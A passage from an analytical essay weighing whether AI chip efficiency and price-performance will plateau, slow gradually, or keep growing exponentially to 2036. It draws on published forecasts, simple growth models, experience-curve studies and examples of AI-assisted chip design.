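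They then repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from its plausible range. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The typical error is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

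This makes a stop before 2036 possible but not likely. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement rate of 40% a year in 2026. At that rate, chips in 2036 would be 111 times as efficient as the H100. If the estimate's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the limit has about a 35% chance of being lower than that. At 26% a year, the rate for 32-bit arithmetic up to 2023, chips in 2036 would be only 25 times as efficient as the H100, and the chance that the limit is lower falls to about 10%.

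The energy argument is stronger under the industry's expectations for the 2030s. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, wire capacitance stays the same, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts and transistors barely move closer together. With these values and 300 wires per operation, their wire formula allows only an 11-fold gain over the H100. Rubin already accounts for a factor of 1.6, if it draws the 1,800 watts that Nvidia assumes. That would leave about 7x, which rules out the constant-rate path without large increases in power per package. The slowing path would still be possible, because it needs only 5.3x by 2036.

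All these estimates apply to conventional digital chips. They exclude reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of turning it into heat, as well as optical links and designs that compute inside the memory. The estimates imply a plateau only if these alternatives remain impractical for another decade.

### Whether power already limits GPUs

A chip's speed is its efficiency multiplied by the power it draws, so a limit on efficiency does not directly limit speed. Rubin is 4x as fast as the H100 at 16 bits because it draws 2.6x as much power and is 1.6x as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in power accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. If manufacturers could no longer increase power, progress at 16 bits would slow sharply.

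Two people argued over this in the comments under Veedrac's 2021 essay on Moore's law and the pace of progress. One of them, jacob_cannell, claimed that power, not the number of transistors, was already the main constraint on GPUs. A chip that cannot draw more power has to leave any extra transistors idle, as so-called dark silicon, unless clock speed or energy per switch falls. He or she pointed out that Nvidia could not sell a consumer GPU that used three kilowatts.

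Veedrac replied that desktop GPUs run well beyond their most efficient speed. Doubling the power of a top GPU would make it much less than twice as fast, and halving the power would slow it only a little. Laptop versions of the same dies work much more efficiently at lower power. Manufacturers could therefore add transistors and run them more slowly, getting more total work from the same power. Better cooling was also available. Veedrac conceded that an exponential trend would soon use up this room for improvement.

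The power draw of data-centre chips has since risen from a few hundred watts to well over a thousand. This supports Veedrac's view that the power limits of 2021 were not final. But the commenter was right that efficiency was improving too slowly to deliver the performance gains on its own.

The commenter also gave a 65% chance that standard GPUs and similar chips would do 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do 100 times as many. About 2x of the tenfold gain would come from manufacturing and 5x from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Veedrac was more pessimistic, because even transistor density would not grow tenfold by 2028 if its trend continued, and energy efficiency usually improves more slowly than density.

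The table compares Rubin with the 400-watt version of the A100, the leading chip when they wrote. Rubin's figures again assume 1,800 watts. The A100's 8-bit figure is for integers, which it processes at twice its 16-bit speed.

| Number format | A100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 2.2 | 2.9x |
| 8-bit on both | 1.6 | 9.7 | 6x |
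| 16-bit on the A100, 4-bit on Rubin | 0.78 | 19 | 25x |

At 16 bits the forecast will probably fail. The gain so far is about 19% a year, which would bring it to only 4.4x by the end of 2028. The gain is just 1.8x when measured from the 250-watt A100 that the commenter mentioned in the discussion. Progress has also been slow at AMD. Its *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists the MI325X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, which makes it slightly less efficient than Nvidia's H100 from two years earlier.

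At 8 bits, chips would have to improve another 1.6x by 2028 to meet the forecast, which one good generation could deliver. If smaller formats count, the forecast has already come true. The commenter's reference to low-precision circuits suggests that they should count, although it could also mean better circuits at a fixed precision.

Veedrac reviewed the forecast in *The pace of progress 4 years later*, using an estimate from the AI model Claude. The estimated gain so far was about 2.9x for both 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers, which Claude extrapolated to roughly 8x by 2028. That looks high, since a gain of 2.9x in four years compounds to only about 6x in seven.

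Smaller formats do benefit users. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* reports that its MI355X, using 4-bit numbers, produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second as the MI325X did with 8-bit numbers, with no loss of accuracy. This is the company's own claim, and the comparison reflects a newer chip as well as a smaller format. The gain also fits the plateau view fairly well. Nearly 9x of the 25x in the last row of the table came from going from 16 bits to 4, and chips that already use 4 bits have little room to repeat that gain.

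### Earlier announcements of the end of Moore's law

The obvious objection is that people have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law many times. Veedrac's 2021 essay quotes a warning from around the turn of the century and notes that transistor density had since risen about 300-fold. By 2021, Jensen Huang had declared Moore's law finished, and he still calls it dead, according to *The pace of progress 4 years later*.

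Some failed predictions were based on careful engineering. According to Ho and colleagues, leakage from switched-off transistors grew from about 0.01% of the power used for switching to about 10% as transistors shrank from 1,000 nm to 100 nm. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would dominate chips' power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted transistors with raised fins, which leak far less, and a 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use.

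Ho and colleagues also cite a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. The H100 performs nearly 50 billion on its ordinary arithmetic units. It uses newer technology, so this doesn't disprove the estimate, but it shows how quickly a limit on one technology can become irrelevant.

A defender of the plateau view can reply that these failed predictions were wrong about when the limit would arrive, which doesn't show that there is no limit. Engineers got around leakage by changing the transistor's shape, but transistors of any shape are still limited by the size of atoms. The list of false alarms is also selective, because it counts only predictions about a trend that survived. Other computing trends did end, sometimes abruptly, as Dennard scaling did. The density of DRAM, the usual type of main memory, now doubles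 only about once a decade. According to Veedrac's review, the newest 2 nm-class processes increase the density of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, by just under 20%, after years of almost no progress.

This reply is convincing about individual trends. Past false alarms are no reason to think that transistors will keep shrinking until 2036. But chips kept improving after Dennard scaling ended because designers found substitutes, such as tensor cores, smaller number formats and larger packages. AI chips would stop improving only if these substitutes also ran out and no new ones replaced them. Epoch AI's model predicts a plateau because it leaves out most of these substitutes.

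## The view that improvement will continue at a falling rate

People who expect improvement to slow without stopping accept that each of these substitutes will run out. They expect this to happen at different times, so some will still improve chips after others have stopped. Several published forecasts contain parts of this argument, but they differ on what will slow down and when.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

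The 2022 essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, by the pseudonymous writer porby, comes closest to the forecast. porby predicted that the energy efficiency of computing, which has improved exponentially (Koomey's law), would keep improving "with gradually slowing doubling times", and that costs would keep falling for the next 5 to 20 years, also at a slowing pace. porby gave a 70% chance that AI hardware would be at least 100 times as efficient by 2043. That leaves room for a large slowdown, because efficiency would improve about 270x in those 21 years if it kept doubling every 2.6 years, the rate porby used for Koomey's law.

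porby estimated the remaining room from Landauer's principle. The 350-watt version of the H100 does 378 trillion operations a second in its tensor cores' substitute for 32-bit arithmetic. If each operation erases 128 bits at 65°C, a second's work must release at least 0.16 millijoules of heat. The chip uses 350 joules, or about 2.2 million times as much. Efficiency could double 21 times before reaching that limit, which would take about 55 years at the old pace. porby doubted that real chips could come close to it, but thought another 1,000x was feasible before progress seriously flattened, and expected stagnation between 2040 and 2060.

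Porby's 70% forecast is optimistic compared with Ho and colleagues' central estimate that conventional chips can reach at most 207 times the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. Their margin of error implies about a one-in-three chance that even 100x is impossible at that format. A 70% forecast would then leave almost no allowance for ordinary engineering failures. The forecast is easier to defend if gains from smaller number formats count, and they probably do, since porby was predicting efficiency on machine-learning tasks.

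porby did not forecast the speed of individual chips or attach an economic condition, and expected little slowdown in the near term. Nvidia claimed that the H100 would train a model like GPT-3 about four times as fast as the A100, although it has only 1.5 times as many transistors. porby thought that designers would eventually use up the easiest gains from specialising chips for AI, but that this would not matter much. Scaling would stop only if specialised design and manufacturing both stopped improving.

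Veedrac's 2021 essay gives a reason to think that chip manufacturing still has much room to improve. At the time, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028. Veedrac calculated that this would allow about a billion transistors per square millimetre, 20 times as many as on Nvidia's GPUs of the A100's generation. Manufacturers could then stack transistors in layers. Epoch AI summarises the essay as a case for 20 to 100 times the density, depending on whether stacking works. One of Veedrac's own sketches is even denser: a block of 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick, would hold about 100 trillion transistors on a base of 30 by 30 millimetres, or roughly 2,000 times the 2021 density per square millimetre of base. Veedrac presented these figures as rough estimates of what physics allows and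 set no date for stacking.

A chip's speed grows more slowly than its number of transistors. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, has 9.4 times as many transistors as a leading card from 2011 but runs games only 5.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, speed grew about three-quarters as much as the number of transistors. At that ratio, a 20x gain in density would make chips of the same size about 9x as fast. Veedrac expected AI to benefit at least as reliably, because its calculations are more regular than those in games.

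According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the IRDS now expects the wire spacing it had forecast for 2028 to arrive in 2033. If density is delayed by the same five years, the 20x gain will take 12 years instead of 7, and the implied growth rate will fall from 53% a year to 28%.

Other forecasts concern price. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra modelled how much computation a dollar would buy. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she assumed that the amount would double every 2.5 years and then level off by 2100, after improving about a millionfold. She used a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has the form

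P(t) = K / (1 + (K/P₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

where P₀ is the starting value, K the ceiling and r the growth rate far below the ceiling. The relative growth rate is

g(t) = r · (1 − P/K)

so growth slows noticeably only when P is a sizeable fraction of K. Cotra's model starts from 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025 and has a ceiling of 10²⁴. An ordinary logistic curve with these values grows by 32% a year for decades. Its growth rate falls 10% below the starting value only in about 2070, and reaches half of it in about 2078. Over the next ten years, it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

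Cotra also listed possible sources of the gains in roughly the first 20 years, and this list fits the falling-rate view better than her curve does. She allowed 3x for better transistors, 6x for designing chips around AI, and 2x for each of three ways to lower costs: chip companies could spread their research costs over more years, buyers could spread the purchase price over a longer working life, and production runs could be larger and more intensely optimised. Multiplied together, these factors give 144x, or 28% a year over 20 years.

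Only the first two factors, which together give an 18x gain, improve the chips themselves, by about 16% a year. Two of the cost savings depend on slower progress, because chips stay on sale and in use for longer when their successors offer less improvement. Price-performance could therefore keep growing at a steady rate even as individual chips improved more slowly.

Chips can stop improving on one measure before another. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm node, and by 2023 was back at its level of around 2005, according to Asterisk, even as density kept rising. But neither of the magazine's two scenarios for the future is a gradual slowdown. In one, stacked designs keep Moore's law going until 2040 and chips become about 100,000 times faster. In the other, speed rises about a hundredfold by 2030 and then stops. Both figures imply that speed doubles every year,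 although in the same article the doubling time for GPUs is about two years. At that slower pace, the gains would be about 360x by 2040 in the first scenario and 11x by 2030 in the second.

### The argument and a numerical model

Put together, these pieces make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several sources of improvement remain.
2. Each source is finite.
3. The sources will run out at different times.
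4. Growth will therefore slow without stopping abruptly.

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose that chip design, larger packages and better transistors each multiply a chip's speed by some factor, and that the logarithm of each factor follows an S-curve. The logarithms add up to

ln P(t) = Σ ln Gᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/sᵢ)) + constant

where Gᵢ is the total gain from source i over its lifetime, mᵢ is the year in which half its logarithmic gain has arrived, and sᵢ sets how long the gain takes. In the table, sᵢ is 2 years for design, 3 for packages and 8 for transistors. These values are illustrations, chosen so that growth starts near 36% a year.

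| | Lifetime gain | Midpoint | Time from 10% to 90% | g in 2026 | g in 2029 | g in 2031 | g in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 4x | 2024 | 9 years | 0.136 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Packages | 4x | 2027 | 13 years | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.021 |
| Transistors | 8x | 2026 | 35 years | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| All three | 128x | | | 0.314 | 0.215 | 0.155 | 0.068 |
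| Yearly gain | | | | 37% | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Speed, with 2026 set to 1 | | | | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The result is close to the slowing path, which reaches 5.3 in 2036. Design contributes the most at first but almost nothing after ten years, while transistors contribute the least at first but about two-thirds of the total by the end. Growth slows mainly because the faster sources run out first. After 2036, speed can rise only another 1.7x, since the model caps it at 9.2 times the 2026 level.

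This model's curve bends earlier than Cotra's because its S-curves apply to the logarithms of the gains. Each source of improvement starts to slow once it has delivered half its logarithmic gain, so a source worth 4x starts to slow once it has made chips twice as fast. Before that midpoint, the source's rate of improvement rises, so adding up finite sources does not guarantee a falling rate. The total rate falls only if the sources past their midpoints slow by more than the sources before their midpoints accelerate.

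### How well the premises hold up

Chips could improve in several ways, but a long list of possible improvements can be misleading. In 2021 Veedrac expected a new kind of memory to replace DRAM, probably within the decade, and named several contenders. Four years later there seemed to be little news about any of them, and a three-dimensional form of DRAM was the more likely successor. Veedrac admitted overestimating the value of "ten prospective solutions to one problem", because new nanotechnologies succeed so rarely. It is safer to count only the sources of improvement that manufacturers already use or have firm plans to use.

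History supports the idea that sources of improvement run out at different times. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, DRAM stagnated around 2010 and the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, but the density of logic circuits kept rising. Losing a source can slow overall improvement without stopping it, as happened with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how their yearly gains shrank once designers could no longer keep speeding up a single processor and had to put several on each chip.

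Manufacturers can also reach the limits at different times by making the cheapest available improvement first and postponing the rest. The IRDS attributes its delay in shrinking wires partly to advanced packaging and better layouts. For example, moving the power wiring to the back of a chip makes circuits more compact without shrinking their smallest features. Such improvements make shrinking wires less urgent, and companies can still do it later. The delay could also mean that shrinking has become too difficult, and Veedrac considers the question unanswered.

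The result depends heavily on when each source of improvement fades. If all three sources in the model followed the same schedule as chip design, and growth still started at 37% a year, chips would be only 2.3 times as fast by 2036. The yearly gain would fall below 5% by 2031 and to 0.4% by 2036. Chip speed would nearly plateau, even though each source faded smoothly.

A shared limit could cause the sources to fail together like this. Extra dies and denser transistors both add circuits that need power, so if manufacturers could no longer increase power per package, they would gain less from both at the same time. The model treats its factors as independent, so it omits this possibility and probably makes the slowdown look smoother than it would be.

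The hardest premise to dispute is that each source of improvement is finite, but forecasters can easily misjudge how large the sources are. Cotra allowed for a 6x gain over about 20 years from all AI-specific design, including low-precision arithmetic. Six years later, Rubin runs nearly nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Cotra's figure was for computation per dollar, so the comparison is inexact, but number formats alone appear to have exceeded it. This could mean that designers have more room for improvement than forecasters can see, or that they have used up most of a limited source unusually early.

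The list of sources may also be incomplete. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, raised this problem in the comments on his essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He was wary of adjusting forecasts for "one-time" gains, because Moore's law probably consists largely of such gains. People know about different ones at different times, and each looks like an exception to whoever notices it.

This objection is serious because a single new source of improvement can remove the slowdown from the model. Suppose a fourth source improves chips 8x over its lifetime, has its midpoint in 2034 and develops as quickly as chip design did. The yearly gain then stays between 31% and 43% for the whole decade, and chips in 2036 are about 24 times as fast as in 2026, slightly more than on the constant-rate path. The fourth source would be hard to notice in 2026, when it would raise the yearly gain only from 37% to 39%.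 *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes the historical version of this objection, that successive S-curves have added up to a steady or even accelerating trend.

The finite-sources argument therefore supports a falling rate only if no large new source of improvement arrives within the decade. This assumption is reasonable for technologies still in the laboratory, since they take many years to reach mass production. It is weaker for changes in chip design, which can reach the market much faster.

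### Forecasts of a slower exponential

Some forecasts predict slower progress without a fall in the rate at which chips improve. The slowdown in Nesov's title refers to the computing power of the largest training systems. He expected this computing power to grow by about 3.55x a year while companies kept raising their spending, and by 1.4x a year once they stopped. The 1.4x is his estimate of annual growth in price-performance, which he held constant until 2050.

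The LessWrong user romeo, who writes as a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a more detailed estimate in a comment on the same essay. romeo thinks that speed per square millimetre of silicon, at a fixed number format, has been growing by about 1.35x a year, and attributes 1.25x to transistor density and about 1.1x to Nvidia's designs. If nobody builds AGI (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) by 2045, romeo expects speed per square millimetre to grow by an average of 1.25x a year until then, and price-performance by 1.4x.

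If these rates stay constant, growth is exponential, and only the first rate is lower than its recent value. At 1.25x a year, speed per square millimetre would rise 9.3x in ten years, well above the slowing path, even without counting any increase in silicon per package.

But romeo's figures are averages, and romeo's reasoning includes a gradual slowdown. romeo expects conventional transistor density to grow by 1.1x to 1.2x a year on average, with possible jumps from new kinds of computing or manufacturing. If growth in speed per square millimetre started at 35% a year and slowed steadily over 20 years, it could still average 25% while ending at about 16%. The average alone therefore doesn't show how romeo expects the rate to change over time.

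The expected growth in density also fits within Veedrac's estimate of the room available. At 1.1x to 1.2x a year, density would rise 2.6x to 6.2x in ten years. If GPU density has grown 25% a year since the A100 in 2020, GPUs have used nearly 4x of Veedrac's 20x and have about 5x left, even without stacking.

The same ambiguity affects a lower estimate from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the results of a forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster's price forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost of computation halves every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's assumptions. Computation per dollar would then grow by an average of 18% a year, but an average calculated from two prices doesn't show whether growth slows between those years.

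romeo's price forecast shows how much the averaging can hide. It includes a one-time 4x gain as Nvidia's profit margins shrink, plus savings of about 5% a year in manufacturing. Spread evenly over 20 years and combined with 1.25x a year in speed per square millimetre, these produce the steady 1.4x. If competition instead cut the margins within ten years, price-performance would grow by about 51% a year in the first decade and 31% in the second. The total gain would be the same, but growth would be sub-exponential.

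## The view that growth will stay exponential or accelerate

The finite-sources argument covers only techniques that are already known. Those who expect steady exponential growth accept that each technique runs out, but they expect engineers to keep finding replacements in time, as they have so far. Others expect growth to speed up, either because improvement in the price-performance of computers has accelerated over the past century or because AI will help design better chips.

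### Successive S-curves

*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genome sequencing that draws lessons from the computer industry, attributes decades of exponential growth in computing to many overlapping S-curves. If the next technique starts improving rapidly as the last one levels off, overall growth continues at roughly the same rate.

For growth to stay exponential, each new technique has to arrive by the time the previous one runs out. At 36% a year, a technique that makes chips four times as fast over its lifetime provides about four and a half years of growth. The constant-rate path, which reaches 22x in 2036, therefore requires a little more than two such techniques in succession. If a replacement came two years late and nothing else improved in the meantime, chips would fall behind the path by a factor of 1.85. They would catch up only if a later technique brought unusually large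 gains.

The argument also lacks a specific next technique. In the comments under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, one reader thought this was normal because new kinds of computing often begin as ideas that engineers dismissed as impractical. The reader favoured spintronics, which represents bits by electron spin and might reuse much of today's manufacturing process. But to keep growth exponential over this decade, a replacement has to reach mass production well before 2036.

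### Wright's law

A second argument for steady growth comes from manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane costs, from which later researchers took the rule that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. In symbols,

C = C₁ · x^(−w)

where x is the number of units ever made, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, whether output goes from 100 to 200 units or from one million to two million.

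Moore's law, in the general form that researchers apply to other technologies, makes cost depend only on the date:

C = C₀ · e^(−mt)

Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws can give identical predictions. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate r, so that x = x₀ · e^(rt), then Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially over time, at the rate m = w · r. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that output had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied. It is therefore hard to tell from past data whether time or production experience drives progress.

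The difference matters when the growth of output changes. Suppose factories have raised their output of a product by 40% a year for a long time. Cumulative output then equals three and a half years of current production and doubles about every two years. If yearly output stops growing, the next doubling takes three and a half years and the one after that takes seven. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, the yearly fall in cost shrinks from about 10% to 6% and then to 3%. Progress becomes sub-exponential even though nobody has reached a physical limit.

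Conversely, Wright's law gives a reason to expect faster progress during the AI boom. But the nine-month doubling in the industry's added computing capacity can't measure this effect, because it already includes improvements in the chips. Factories also learn from making phone and computer processors, and their total output has probably grown much more slowly than their output of AI chips.

Wright's law is also mainly about price. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied cheaper ways of making a fixed design, not new designs. His result therefore supports continued growth in price-performance more than in the speed of individual chips.

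### How well trend forecasts have worked

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws by using the data available at a past date to forecast later costs, then comparing the forecasts with actual costs. The technologies they studied ranged from beer to computer memory, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar error in the same direction.

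The errors grow with the length of the forecast. For example, Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year shifts all later costs upwards. If K is the typical size of a shock, then the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is roughly

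K² · (τ + τ²/n)

where n is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true average rate.

They tested the model on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well.

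In their data, transistor prices fell by 39% a year on average, with K equal to 0.24. At that rate, transistors would become about 150 times cheaper in ten years. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the typical error is a factor of 3.2, which gives a range of about 47 to 470 times cheaper.

If the price-performance of AI chips is equally unpredictable, a steady trend of 36% a year gives a total improvement of between 7x and 70x by 2036, centred on 22x. The slowing path's 5.3x is just below this range. Even if the underlying trend stayed exponential, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of an improvement that small or smaller.

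The test also offers some direct evidence against a slowdown. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to fall below the trend. At longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, but they had less data. A forecast that a trend will slow within ten years therefore goes against how these technologies progressed on average.

That average comes from a favourable sample, because the researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies.

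The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. Extending a 39% yearly fall from that date would have predicted transistors about 400 times cheaper by 2023, but they were no cheaper. By the model's formula, the forecast would have missed by more than four times its typical error, which should almost never happen. The break in the trend made this forecast useless, though Farmer and Lafond, who acknowledge that trends sometimes break, argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

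### Kurzweil's curve and the forecast for 2030

The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. Even on a logarithmic chart, his line curves upwards. One equation for such a curve is

ln P(t) = a + b · e^(ct)

If b and c are positive, the relative growth rate is b · c · e^(ct), which grows exponentially, so doubling times keep getting shorter.

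Others besides Kurzweil have found this pattern. Farmer and Lafond cite two earlier studies in which computers improved super-exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

The 2023 essay on super-exponential growth extended Kurzweil's chart with a gaming GPU, AMD's RX 7600, which offered 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $270. The essay argued that recent estimates of slower growth cover only the GPU era, and therefore only a single S-curve. Ordinary exponential growth from 2023 would make computing about 10 times cheaper by 2030, while the super-exponential curve would make it about 1,000 times cheaper.

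The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's measurement of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The two forecast rows spread the total gain evenly over seven years.

| | Gain per year | Doubling time | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential forecast | 1.4x | 2.1 years | 2.7x | 10x |
| Measured rate | 1.5x | 1.7 years | 3.3x | 16x, if it continues |
| Super-exponential curve at its 2023 pace | 2.1x | 0.93 years | 9x | 180x |
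| Super-exponential forecast | 2.7x | 0.70 years | 19x | 1,000x |

So far, the exponential forecast has been much more accurate. Even the top of Epoch AI's range, 66% a year, is well below the essay's growth rate for 2023. Growth was faster during the switch to Blackwell chips, but only briefly. Epoch AI averages across AI chips, weighted by spending, while the essay uses the best price-performance available. But that difference in method would have to have an enormous effect to explain the gap between 3.3x and 9x or more.

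The forecast of 1,000x also requires faster growth than the curve's stated starting rate, a doubling every 0.93 years, which would yield only about 180x by 2030. Reaching 1,000x would require the doubling time to fall to about half a year by the end of the decade. The author called the figure rough but would not go below 100x, which would still require growth of 93% a year.

A former chip designer who commented on the essay thought growth was already slightly slower than exponential. Using a public list of the cheapest computing systems, the designer found that performance per dollar rose a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003, again by 2012, and again by 2023. These increases took 6, 9 and 11 years, so the yearly gain fell from about 115% to 67% and then to 52%. The rates depend on a few unusually cheap machines, but they fell over a period when they would have risen on the super-exponential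 curve.

The same figures undermine one of the essay's main arguments, that ten-year forecasts based on an exponential trend would have been wrong by growing amounts throughout the past century. Someone who extended the 1997–2003 trend would have predicted a gain of about 4.6 million times between 2003 and 2023, far more than the actual gain of about 10,000 times.

The essay's author replied to critics that price-performance can rise when chips get cheaper, even if they don't get faster. Nvidia has room to cut prices. In the year to January 2024, it reported revenue of $61 billion, production and related costs of $17 billion, and research costs of $9 billion. If it had charged just enough to cover these costs, its customers would have received about 2.3 times as much computing per dollar. AMD, which made the card at the end of the essay's curve, had almost no operating profit to give up.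 Lower margins could therefore bring a useful one-time gain, but nowhere near 1,000x, and they would not improve any individual chip.

### How AI could make chips improve faster

Another commenter objected that nobody had given a theoretical reason for double-exponential growth. Feedback from AI to chip design would be one. Better chips let companies run more and better AI systems, which then help engineers design better chips.

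A simple model shows when this would lead to acceleration. Let P be chip performance, with today's level set to 1. Suppose that a 1% improvement in chips increases the effective research effort by λ%, because AI does more of the work. Suppose also that further progress becomes harder as chips improve, so that the same percentage gain takes β% more effort. The relative growth rate is then

g = k · P^(λ − β)

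where k is today's growth rate. If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates. If they are equal, it stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, it slows. β is probably well above zero, since the industry has needed a growing research effort to keep Moore's law going. The model leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would also add AI research effort, and delays in turning designs into products.

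AI has already saved a lot of design time. When Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build a chip (Computer Weekly, *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*). This used to take eight engineers ten months, but an AI program now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says AI is still a long way from designing chips without people.

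OpenAI reports that it and Broadcom took nine months to bring Jalapeño, their chip for running AI models, from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory. An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, but the company also credits close cooperation between its software engineers and the hardware team. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI, so AI's share of the time saved is unknown.

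AI agents can also design simpler chips largely on their own. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. The agent produced a layout ready for manufacture in 12 hours, although the researchers compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved agent had designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours.

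*ChipOmni* (2026) describes a similar agent that designed a small system-on-chip (a processor with its supporting circuits) without human help once it had started. The layout passed the standard physical checks and covers 5.4 square millimetres. The H100's die is about 150 times larger, and designers of a chip that size also have to compete with the best chips on the market. These agents show that AI can carry out the whole design process, but they do not yet show that it can improve on the work of leading engineers.

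Reports of better performance are fewer and cover smaller parts of the chip. In *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Dally says an AI system called PrefixRL designs arithmetic circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs. The system tries to reduce the circuits' area and power while keeping them fast enough.

Google has used AI to help design several generations of its TPUs. Its AlphaChip system arranges blocks of circuits on the chip, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports shorter wires than in layouts by Google's engineers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying grids of numbers. Engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a regular tool for optimising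 the next generation of TPUs, but gave no figure for how much faster or more efficient the chips had become.

A large improvement in one type of circuit can make little difference to a whole chip. Suppose arithmetic circuits use a third of a chip's power, and AI finds designs for all of them that use 25% less. The chip would use about 8% less power. If designers used the saving to increase speed, the chip would become about 9% faster, which equals just over three months of progress at 36% a year. AI would have to keep finding such gains, or find much larger ones, to raise the long-run growth rate noticeably.

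### Factories and experiments

Time saved in design speeds up progress only if it lets companies release better chips sooner. If each generation is G times as fast as the last and generations arrive T years apart, then the continuous annual growth rate is g = ln G / T. At 36% growth a year, each two-year generation is 1.85 times as fast as the last. Suppose design takes one of those two years. If AI halved the design time, generations would arrive every 18 months and growth would rise to 51% a year. Instant design would raise it to 85%, or 1.85x a year, still far below the 2.7x a year that the super-exponential forecast requires.

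Even these figures depend on each generation bringing the same gain as before. Much of that gain comes from new manufacturing processes, memory and packaging, which are developed on their own schedules. If designers released chips more often on the same process, each release would probably bring a smaller improvement. Chip companies also work on several generations at once, so shortening one project doesn't necessarily bring the next release forward by the same amount.

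Manufacturing is harder to speed up because engineers have to test ideas on physical equipment. An existing factory can make a new chip design, but a better lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, may need a new or rebuilt factory. Researchers demonstrated optics for an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986, but chipmakers began using the technology in mass production only around 2019.

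AI could shorten this work by replacing some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. But engineers still have to build the process, find out where the simulation was wrong and learn to produce working chips in volume. AI that could run laboratories and build factories would weaken this objection, although expanding the supply of equipment and energy would also take time.

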